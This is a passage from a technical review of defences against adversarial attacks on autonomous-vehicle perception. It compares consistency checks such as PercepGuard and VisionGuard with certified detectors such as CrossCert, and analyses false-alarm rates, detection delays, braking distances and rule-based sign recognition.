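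Part of the difference may arise because Man and colleagues mainly attacked cars and trucks, while Yu and colleagues also attacked pedestrians and cyclists. PercepGuard's network identified every vehicle correctly but often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles, so it found the right label for only 72.7% of the attacked objects.

The way Yu and colleagues trained PercepGuard may also have contributed. They say the network learned to associate boxes distorted by attacks with vehicles, which biased it towards classifying objects as vehicles. The original PercepGuard learned only from ordinary driving. If the re-test added attacked tracks to the training data, the 23.3% may partly reflect that change and not the published design.

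*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) offers a less informative comparison. It presents a defence that counters adversarial patches with patches of its own, and compares it with PercepGuard on 147 tracks of cars that an attack had caused to be misclassified as pedestrians. PercepGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.781, while three versions of the new defence scored 0.812 to 0.834.

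With equal numbers of attacked and clean tracks, a 99% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would give an F1 score of 0.97, while raising an alarm on every track would give 0.67. PercepGuard therefore did much worse than its original results would suggest, but we can't tell from a single F1 score whether it missed attacks or raised false alarms.

The newest of these comparisons, *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (January 2026), reports 92.1% correction accuracy on nuScenes, up from 86.5% for an earlier defence, and a computing time of 19 milliseconds, down from 42. The earlier defence is probably PhySense, which took 41 to 44 milliseconds on the same dataset in Yu and colleagues' tests. If so, the 86.5% is about 12 percentage points below the 98% its creators reported.

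In all these comparisons, the researchers' own defence performed best. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to tune their own system, choose attacks it was built to stop, and often run a rival with its default settings on data it wasn't designed for. The drop from 98% to 86.5% is larger than most of the differences between defences, so a ranking based on figures from separate papers would be unreliable.

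Yu and colleagues also tested two defences that clean the image. Jujutsu looks for a suspicious region and replaces it, while DiffPure rebuilds the whole image with a generative model. The detector then correctly labelled only 11.4% of attacked objects with Jujutsu and 25.3% with DiffPure. Jujutsu missed 79.8% of attacks, and the regions it replaced often covered only part of the patch. DiffPure changed the label in 98.2% of attacked images, but usually to another wrong one. Its model was trained on 256 × 256 pixel images, whereas the detector used 416 × 416, and the rebuilt vehicles sometimes had repeated wheel shapes.

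Cleaning images doesn't produce false alarms, but it can introduce large errors even when the noise being removed has little effect. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to OpenPilot's images, its distance estimates at 60 to 80 metres changed by an average of only 14 centimetres. Randomly resizing and padding the noisy images changed the estimates by 24 metres.

### How many alarms would be real

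Attacks on real roads are presumably rare, which makes the false positive rate more important than the detection rate. Suppose a share *a* of tracks is under attack, a check detects a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

*ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

If one track in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 0.2% of its alarms are real. A car that tracks 20 new objects a minute would track 10,000 in a little over eight hours and raise about 500 false alarms and one real one. The table shows how the share of real alarms changes with the false positive rate. The second row uses the rates from Yu and colleagues' re-test of PercepGuard.

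| Detection rate | False positive rate per track | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per 10,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 95.9% | 23.3% | 0.04% | 2,330 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% | 1 |

The attack rate in this example is invented, and the true rate is probably much lower. If one track in a million were attacked, even the check in the last row would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would hardly change these figures. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would reduce the number of false alarms tenfold.

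The experiments are too small to measure such low rates. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 independent clean tracks with no false alarms.

### VisionGuard's false alarms

Han and colleagues measured VisionGuard's false positive rate per run. In one simulation experiment, they varied the length of the warning period, during which VisionGuard adds up the differences between the car's predicted and actual motion. Each row of the table is based on 20 clean runs and 20 attacked ones.

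| Starting speed | Warning period | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 80 steps | 95% | 0% |
| 45 km/h | 100 steps | 100% | 0% |
| 45 km/h | 120 steps | 100% | 10% |
| 90 km/h | 30 steps | 95% | 0% |
| 90 km/h | 50 steps | 100% | 0% |
| 90 km/h | 70 steps | 100% | 5% |

A longer warning period gives the total more time to reach the threshold, with or without an attack. The best period at 45 km/h was twice as long as the best one at 90 km/h, so a car would probably have to adjust the period to its speed. With only 20 clean runs, a measured false-alarm rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

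Another experiment casts doubt on the perfect scores. When the researchers varied the alarm threshold over 20 clean and 20 attacked runs, SLAP's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.89. This means that a clean run looked more suspicious than an attacked one in about 44 of the 400 possible pairs. Each clean run appears in only 20 pairs, so at least three clean runs must have looked more suspicious than the least suspicious attack. A threshold low enough to catch every attack would have caused false alarms in at least those three runs, or 15% of the clean runs. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the rows that show perfect detection and no false alarms.

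Han and colleagues also tested VisionGuard on a small driverless vehicle on a closed campus road. The vehicle started 10 metres from a printed stop sign at 5 metres per second. VisionGuard detected the attack in all 30 runs. With clean signs, it raised no false alarms when the sign was on the left and a false alarm in one run in 30 (3.3%) when the sign was on the right. It also detected the attack in all 15 scenarios with one or two pedestrians walking nearby.

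In simulation, heavy rain and dense fog caused false alarms, but light rain and light fog did not. In a check of 30 real videos, the only failure was on a very bumpy road, where the camera image blurred. In each case, the object detector made mistakes without an attack, and these mistakes led to irregular driving.

Such alarms are false only in the sense that nobody attacked the car. Its perception was unreliable, and slowing down may have been sensible. But they make an average false positive rate misleading, because a check could go for weeks without a false alarm in dry weather, then raise one every few minutes in fog, when an unexpected stop is especially dangerous.

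### How far the car travels before the alarm

At 45 km/h, or 12.5 metres a second, a car would travel about 82 metres during VisionGuard's 6.54-second delay for SLAP. Han and colleagues began their drive towards a real stop sign from a shorter distance, 50 metres.

The delays in the three-way test appear to be measured from the start of the run, when the car may still have been far from the sign. In VisionGuard's main tests, the alarm for SLAP came at frame 65, or 6.5 seconds into a run, but at frame 35 when the car was already moving at the start. PercepGuard's delay was 6.73 seconds, although Han and colleagues say it needs only four or five frames. Most of its delay must have passed before the detector produced a mislabelled track long enough to check.

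The two delays for ShapeShifter may not refer to the same attack. In the main tests, VisionGuard raised the alarm at frame 65 when ShapeShifter changed the sign's label and at frame 50 when it hid the sign. The 5.03-second delay in the three-way comparison matches the hiding version, which PercepGuard can't detect.

The time between VisionGuard's first warning and its alarm is a better measure of how long the system takes to decide. The next table gives these times for the main simulation tests, in which VisionGuard detected the attack in all 10 runs of each test. The last column shows how far a car would travel in that time at a steady 45 km/h.

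| Attack | Goal | Warning | Alarm | Time between | Distance at 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP | hide a stop sign | frame 35 | frame 65 | 3.0 s | 38 m |
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | mislabel a stop sign | frame 40 | frame 65 | 2.5 s | 31 m |
| ShapeShifter | mislabel a stop sign | frame 35 | frame 65 | 3.0 s | 38 m |
| ShapeShifter | hide a stop sign | frame 25 | frame 50 | 2.5 s | 31 m |
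| AdvCam, a natural-looking pattern | mislabel a stop sign | frame 45 | frame 50 | 0.5 s | 6 m |
| Nested-AE, a printed patch | create a false stop sign | frame 25 | frame 35 | 1.0 s | 13 m |
| 3D-printed bench | hide the bench | frame 35 | frame 60 | 2.5 s | 31 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 45 km/h can first detect a stop sign from 50 metres away. Braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it would need 26 metres to stop, leaving 24 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to discover the attack and start braking. By this estimate, VisionGuard's alarm would come too late for a comfortable stop at the sign in most of these cases, even if the warning came as soon as the sign was visible. The alarm could still limit the danger if the car slowed before or inside the junction.

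The campus tests left similarly little room to stop. The alarm came at frame 40, which is 1.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. At a steady 5 metres per second, the vehicle would have covered 6.7 of the 10 metres to the sign by then. Stopping in the remaining 3.3 metres would require braking harder than 3 metres per second squared.

PercepGuard needs less time to collect evidence. Five frames span 0.4 seconds at 10 frames a second, during which a car at 45 km/h travels 5 metres. DetectorGuard can in principle raise an alarm after a single frame.

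Computing time has less effect on the distance travelled. At 45 km/h, the car moves 1.5 metres while DetectorGuard processes a frame, compared with 40 centimetres for PercepGuard and 4 centimetres for VisionGuard. But a defence must also keep up with the camera. At 10 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds, so DetectorGuard, which takes 117 milliseconds per frame, would fall behind unless it skipped frames or ran on faster hardware. Han and colleagues don't say whether PercepGuard's 32 milliseconds include running the object detector. PercepGuard's own small network should take much less time.

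The separate parts of PhySense at first took about 70 milliseconds in total, and the texture check took more than half of that. Yu and colleagues cut the average to 37 milliseconds by running parts of the program in parallel. In a simulator, adding PhySense moved the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction.

### When a perception error becomes a driving error

A missed attack does no harm if the car still drives correctly. But attacks can cause harm. In a simulation by Han and colleagues, the car failed to stop at a sign that SLAP had hidden intermittently. VisionGuard has an advantage here because it ignores attacks that don't affect the car's motion.

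Commercial cars resisted almost all of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, probably because the cars' software keeps a sign in memory after detecting it. Researchers also tend to design attacks to fool a detector in isolation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already shown that a common design method assumes an unrealistic mix of sign sizes.

Memory helps less with moving objects, because the remembered position soon becomes outdated. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied this in a simulator in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. They altered the list of objects from a LiDAR detector to imitate the effects of physical attacks, without reproducing the attacks themselves, and measured how adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking responded.

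None of the unaltered highway runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs did. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the software treated it as a new object and started braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

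False objects were less dangerous to the car itself, but they made it brake hard in 41.8% of highway runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the false object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. None of these runs ended in a collision with the false object, though sudden braking increases the risk that a vehicle behind will hit the car.

When the detector overestimated distances by 20%, the car braked half a second late on average. In 18.7% of runs, the time to collision (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) fell below one second.

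The exact percentages may not be reliable. Ganiuly and colleagues set emergency braking to start when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and report that it never fell below 1.6 seconds in normal runs. Yet emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of those runs, which they don't explain. Their tracker was also very simple, and one that kept predicting the hidden vehicle's position for half a second might have prevented many of the crashes.

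If losing sight of a vehicle for 0.4 seconds can cause a crash, an alarm that takes one to three seconds will often come too late. PercepGuard would be fast enough at 30 frames a second, but it can't check a vehicle that the detector no longer reports. A better tracker may therefore help more than an alarm against short attacks that hide moving vehicles.

### What the car can do after an alarm

When VisionGuard detects an attack, the car ignores further commands from its planner and slows gradually to a stop. VisionGuard can't identify the object responsible, so it has little basis for a more precise response. Stopping may be reasonable near a junction at 45 km/h, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, and frequent false alarms would make such stops common. An attacker could also stop traffic deliberately with a sign designed to trigger the alarm.

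PercepGuard identifies which object is suspicious. Man and colleagues recommend warning the planner about that object but not telling it to ignore the object, because if the alarm is false, the car could ignore a real person, which could be fatal. When a label is in doubt, the planner could choose an action that is safe under either label. If the object ahead might be a car or a pedestrian, for example, the planner could gradually increase the gap, which avoids both hitting a person and braking hard in traffic.

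If PhySense's suggested label is correct, the car could continue almost normally, but a planner that used a wrong label without checking it would receive no warning that the label was in doubt.

Ganiuly and colleagues tried three changes to the control software that don't require the car to recognise an attack. The car checks that an obstacle persists briefly before making an emergency stop, limits sudden changes in braking, and slows down when its perception becomes unstable. They report that these changes reduced the risk of collision and the number of unnecessary emergency stops.

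The waiting rule has the same trade-off as an alarm threshold. Requiring an object to persist for 0.3 seconds would have prevented most of the false emergency stops in the tests, but a car travelling at 90 km/h would start braking for a real obstacle 7.5 metres later. Slowing down slightly at the first sign of trouble, and braking hard only if the evidence persists, would reduce the harm from both false alarms and late braking.

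## Can the two kinds of defence be combined?

The simplest combination runs a certified detector and a consistency check side by side. Whether the certified-detection guarantee still holds depends on how the car responds to their alarms. It holds if the car reacts whenever either defence raises an alarm, because the consistency check can then only add alarms.

If the car reacts only when both the certified defence and the consistency check raise an alarm, the guarantee is lost. An attacker who sets off the certified alarm could still succeed by evading the consistency check, which has no proven guarantee. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *CrossCert* that a certified detector loses its guarantee if a condition is added to its alarm rule and nothing else is changed. The car could instead slow down after one alarm and brake hard after two, but the guarantee would then cover only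 the slowing.

### False alarms and missed attacks

Suppose one defence has a false positive rate of 5% per drive and the other 3%. If the car reacts to either alarm, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%, provided the false alarms are independent. Even if they aren't, the rate can't exceed 8%. If the car reacts only when both defences raise an alarm, the rate falls to 0.15% if the false alarms are independent, and is at most 3% if they aren't.

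DetectorGuard's 1.7% false-alarm rate is per image and PercepGuard's 5% is per track, so the two must be converted to the same unit before they are compared. At 10 frames a second and 20 new tracks a minute, DetectorGuard would raise about ten false alarms a minute and PercepGuard about one.

Missed attacks are harder to predict. Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. A small, distant object could cause both to fail, because it is hard to certify and its track may be too short to check. An adaptive attacker would look for such cases. But defences that cover different attacks can complement each other, as DetectorGuard and PercepGuard did when Han and colleagues tested them on a hidden sign and a mislabelled one.

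### Two certified defences that check each other

CrossCert is a consistency check with a proof. It runs two certified recovery defences on the same picture, one based on double masking and the other on voting. It returns the label from double masking and raises an alarm if the voting label differs.

Suppose both defences label a clean picture "stop". The basic guarantee depends on which of them can certify it:

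- If both can, no patch within the limit can change either label. CrossCert returns "stop" and never raises an alarm.
- If only the voting defence can, a patch might make double masking return "Speed Limit 45". The voting label is still "stop", so the disagreement triggers the alarm.
- If only double masking can, the returned label stays "stop", but a patch might change the voting label and cause an unnecessary alarm.

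The full version can also certify some pictures that neither defence certifies alone. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels that each defence might give. If the two lists never share a label for the same position, no single patch can make both defences give the same wrong answer. For this proof, Zhou and colleagues modified double masking to raise an alarm whenever it falls back on the most common label.

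With ordinary certified detection, an attacker can use a sticker to keep setting off the alarm, but this isn't possible when both defences certify the picture. The table shows how often CrossCert provided each guarantee on ImageNet.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified detection | Certified correct with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 39.5% |
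| 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 35.5% |

ViP, a detector that offers only the ordinary guarantee, certified 74.0% of images against a 2% patch. CrossCert therefore certifies fewer images in exchange for protection against deliberate alarms.

CrossCert's proof doesn't assume that its two defences make independent errors, but each defence must have its own proof against the same kind of patch. They must also make different mistakes to be useful together, because two identical defences would never disagree. Both use the same pixels, so CrossCert adds no evidence about the motion or shape of real objects.

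### Rules about what a sign looks like

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system that uses evidence about a sign's shape, colour and contents. It combines an ordinary sign classifier with smaller networks that detect features such as an octagonal border, an arrow or the digits "50". Logical rules connect these features to the labels.

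KEMLP has two kinds of rule. A permissive rule treats a feature as enough to identify a sign, as in "if it is octagonal, it is a stop sign." A preventative rule treats a feature as necessary, as in "if it is a stop sign, it is octagonal." The rules and the classifier each have a weight. The score for an answer is the total weight of the rules it satisfies, plus the classifier's weight if the classifier agrees. The probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

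Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2 and each of the two octagon rules has a weight of 3. Stickers make the classifier output "not a stop sign", but the smaller networks still detect an octagon. "Stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 6. "Not a stop sign" gets 2 from the classifier and 3 from the preventative rule, which only a "stop sign" output can break, so it scores 5. KEMLP therefore outputs "stop sign", with a probability of *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + *e*⁵), or 73%.

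Gürel and colleagues proved conditions under which these rules improve average accuracy over a mixture of clean and attacked images. The proof assumes that the networks make independent errors once the true label and the presence or absence of an attack are fixed. Suppose there are *n* networks for each kind of rule. Let *α* be the chance that a network gives evidence for the right answer, and *ε* the chance that it gives evidence for the wrong one. If these rates are the same for every network, KEMLP is guaranteed to beat the classifier when

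[*a* − ½ + *n*(*α* − *ε*)] / (*n* + 1) > √[4 ln(1/(1 − *A*)) / (*n* + 1)]

Here *A* is the classifier's accuracy over the whole mixture, and *a* is its accuracy on either the clean or the attacked images. The condition must hold for both values of *a*.

For example, suppose half the images are attacked, and the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. With *α* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.2, the condition requires at least 11 networks of each kind. The road-sign system had only one rule of each kind per sign. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system could still improve accuracy. However, this theorem doesn't explain the improvement that Gürel and colleagues measured.

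The independence assumption is also doubtful for this system because the smaller networks all rely on the same program, GrabCut, to separate the sign from its background. An attack that makes GrabCut fail could therefore affect them all. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem predicts average accuracy and gives no certificate for an individual image.

The experiments used 12 types of German sign, with American stop signs replacing the German ones in the sticker test. Gürel and colleagues digitally added Eykholt and colleagues' stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. The classifier alone labelled 5% of the stickered signs correctly, compared with 87.5% for KEMLP, and both labelled all the clean pictures correctly. A classifier trained on images partly covered by small adversarial patches labelled 90% of the stickered signs correctly without the rules and 100% with them.

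The 87.5% is 35 pictures out of 40, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 96%. Gürel and colleagues also reported the best results from several training settings, which probably makes the figure optimistic. More importantly, the stickers targeted the classifier, not the rules. They left the octagonal border recognisable, but an adaptive attacker could try to disguise it. The researchers did target the whole system with other types of attack, but only through a substitute network trained to imitate it.

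Border shape also can't distinguish one speed limit from another, so KEMLP has to read the digits, which an attacker can alter too. Extending the system to all 43 sign types in the German dataset would require many more detailed rules.

### Certifying the rules as well as the networks

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed certificates for individual inputs to this kind of system. They combined the networks' outputs in a Markov logic network, which scores combinations of statements by the weighted rules they satisfy. The paper's code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, includes an experiment on road signs.

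The certificate has two stages. The first uses randomised smoothing to limit how much an attack of a given size can change each network's confidence. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack of length 0.25, a 95% confidence in "octagon" can't fall below 87%, and an 80% confidence in "stop" can't fall below 63%. The second stage, reasoning, must then limit how much the final answer can change when all the confidences vary within their ranges.

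This approach allows for an attack that pushes every network to the worst end of its range at once, so it doesn't assume that the networks' errors are independent. It needs a valid range for each network. Calculating the exact worst case for the rules is also extremely hard computationally, so Yang and colleagues derived a bound instead.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids separate bounds by treating the networks and rules as one classifier and applying randomised smoothing to the whole system. It replaces the slow logical calculation with a neural network that approximates it. The certificate's validity does not depend on the auxiliary networks being accurate or independent, but the system certifies fewer images if they are unreliable.

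The rules helped much more with pictures of animals than with German road signs. On the animal pictures, they raised certified accuracy from 36.0% with the best earlier method to 61.8%, against attacks of length up to 2.0. On the signs, they raised it only from 83.3% to 84.4%, against attacks of length up to 0.4. The earlier method already did well on signs, which left less room for improvement.

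As with other randomised smoothing certificates, these limits are far too small to cover the changes a sticker makes to an image. The road-sign certificate doesn't cover even a single pixel changed from black to white.

### Comparing scene graphs from a camera and LiDAR

Logical rules can also describe how objects relate to one another. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes comparing scene graphs from a camera and LiDAR. A scene graph represents each object as a node and each relationship, such as "in front of" or "near", as a link. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

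In a frustum attack, false LiDAR data moves an object nearer or farther along the camera's line of sight. The false 3D box still lines up with the object in the camera image, so a check that only compares boxes finds no contradiction. Hallyburton and Pajic report that an attack can move a vehicle by more than 40 metres while keeping an IoU above 0.9 in the image. Since an object of fixed size looks smaller when it is farther away, such a large shift would seem to require resizing the box too. A separate check on the vehicle's size might therefore reveal the attack.

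The camera's graph came from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, prompted to describe the relationships in the image. The LiDAR graph came from an ordinary detector and geometric rules. In a simulated CARLA scene containing a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the two graphs agreed before the attack. After the attack moved the van, they differed on the relative positions of the van and the truck.

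This feasibility study shows that a scene graph can reveal an attack that box matching misses. It doesn't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate, and no proof supports the comparison. The foundation model could misdescribe an ordinary scene, and an attack might move an object without changing any of its listed relationships. Like SCEME's context checks, the comparison needs other objects in the scene.

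Hallyburton and Pajic argue that certified methods based on sampling LiDAR points can't stop attacks that move a whole object, because the object's shape stays the same. This is a fair criticism of certificates that protect only a label, since a classifier can correctly identify a van even when the car has the van's position wrong.

### The missing limit on boxes and tracks

A physical consistency check uses positions, sizes and speeds, but the threat models behind image certificates limit only changes to pixels. To prove that such a check will work, researchers would need to show how far an attack within the pixel limit can move the detector's boxes.

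Suppose a check raises an alarm when an object labelled "person" moves faster than 12 metres per second, roughly the top speed of an elite sprinter. A patch makes the detector label a car "person" while the car is travelling at 18 metres per second. If the attack can shift each measurement of the car's position by at most *e* metres, two measurements taken *T* seconds apart must give a speed of at least

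18 − 2*e*/*T*

The alarm is certain to be triggered if this is above 12, which requires *e* to be less than 3*T*. With measurements half a second apart, the proof holds if the attack can't shift the position by 1.5 metres or more. But if the car is moving at 1 metre per second, even perfectly accurate measurements would not trigger the alarm.

Existing certificates don't give a suitable value of *e* for stickers. ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows a box far larger than the object, median smoothing covers only faint changes to the image, and COMMIT covers only changes in a vehicle's angle or distance.

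LiDAR could provide the position if the attacker can alter only the camera image. The LiDAR's normal measurement error would then set the value of *e*. The guarantee would depend on the LiDAR data being genuine, which it would not be under a frustum attack.

A check that uses tracks would need more than a reliable limit for each box, because the tracker might link a box from one vehicle to a box from another and create a believable path that neither vehicle followed. The proof would also have to rule out such mistakes or show that the check raises an alarm when they happen.
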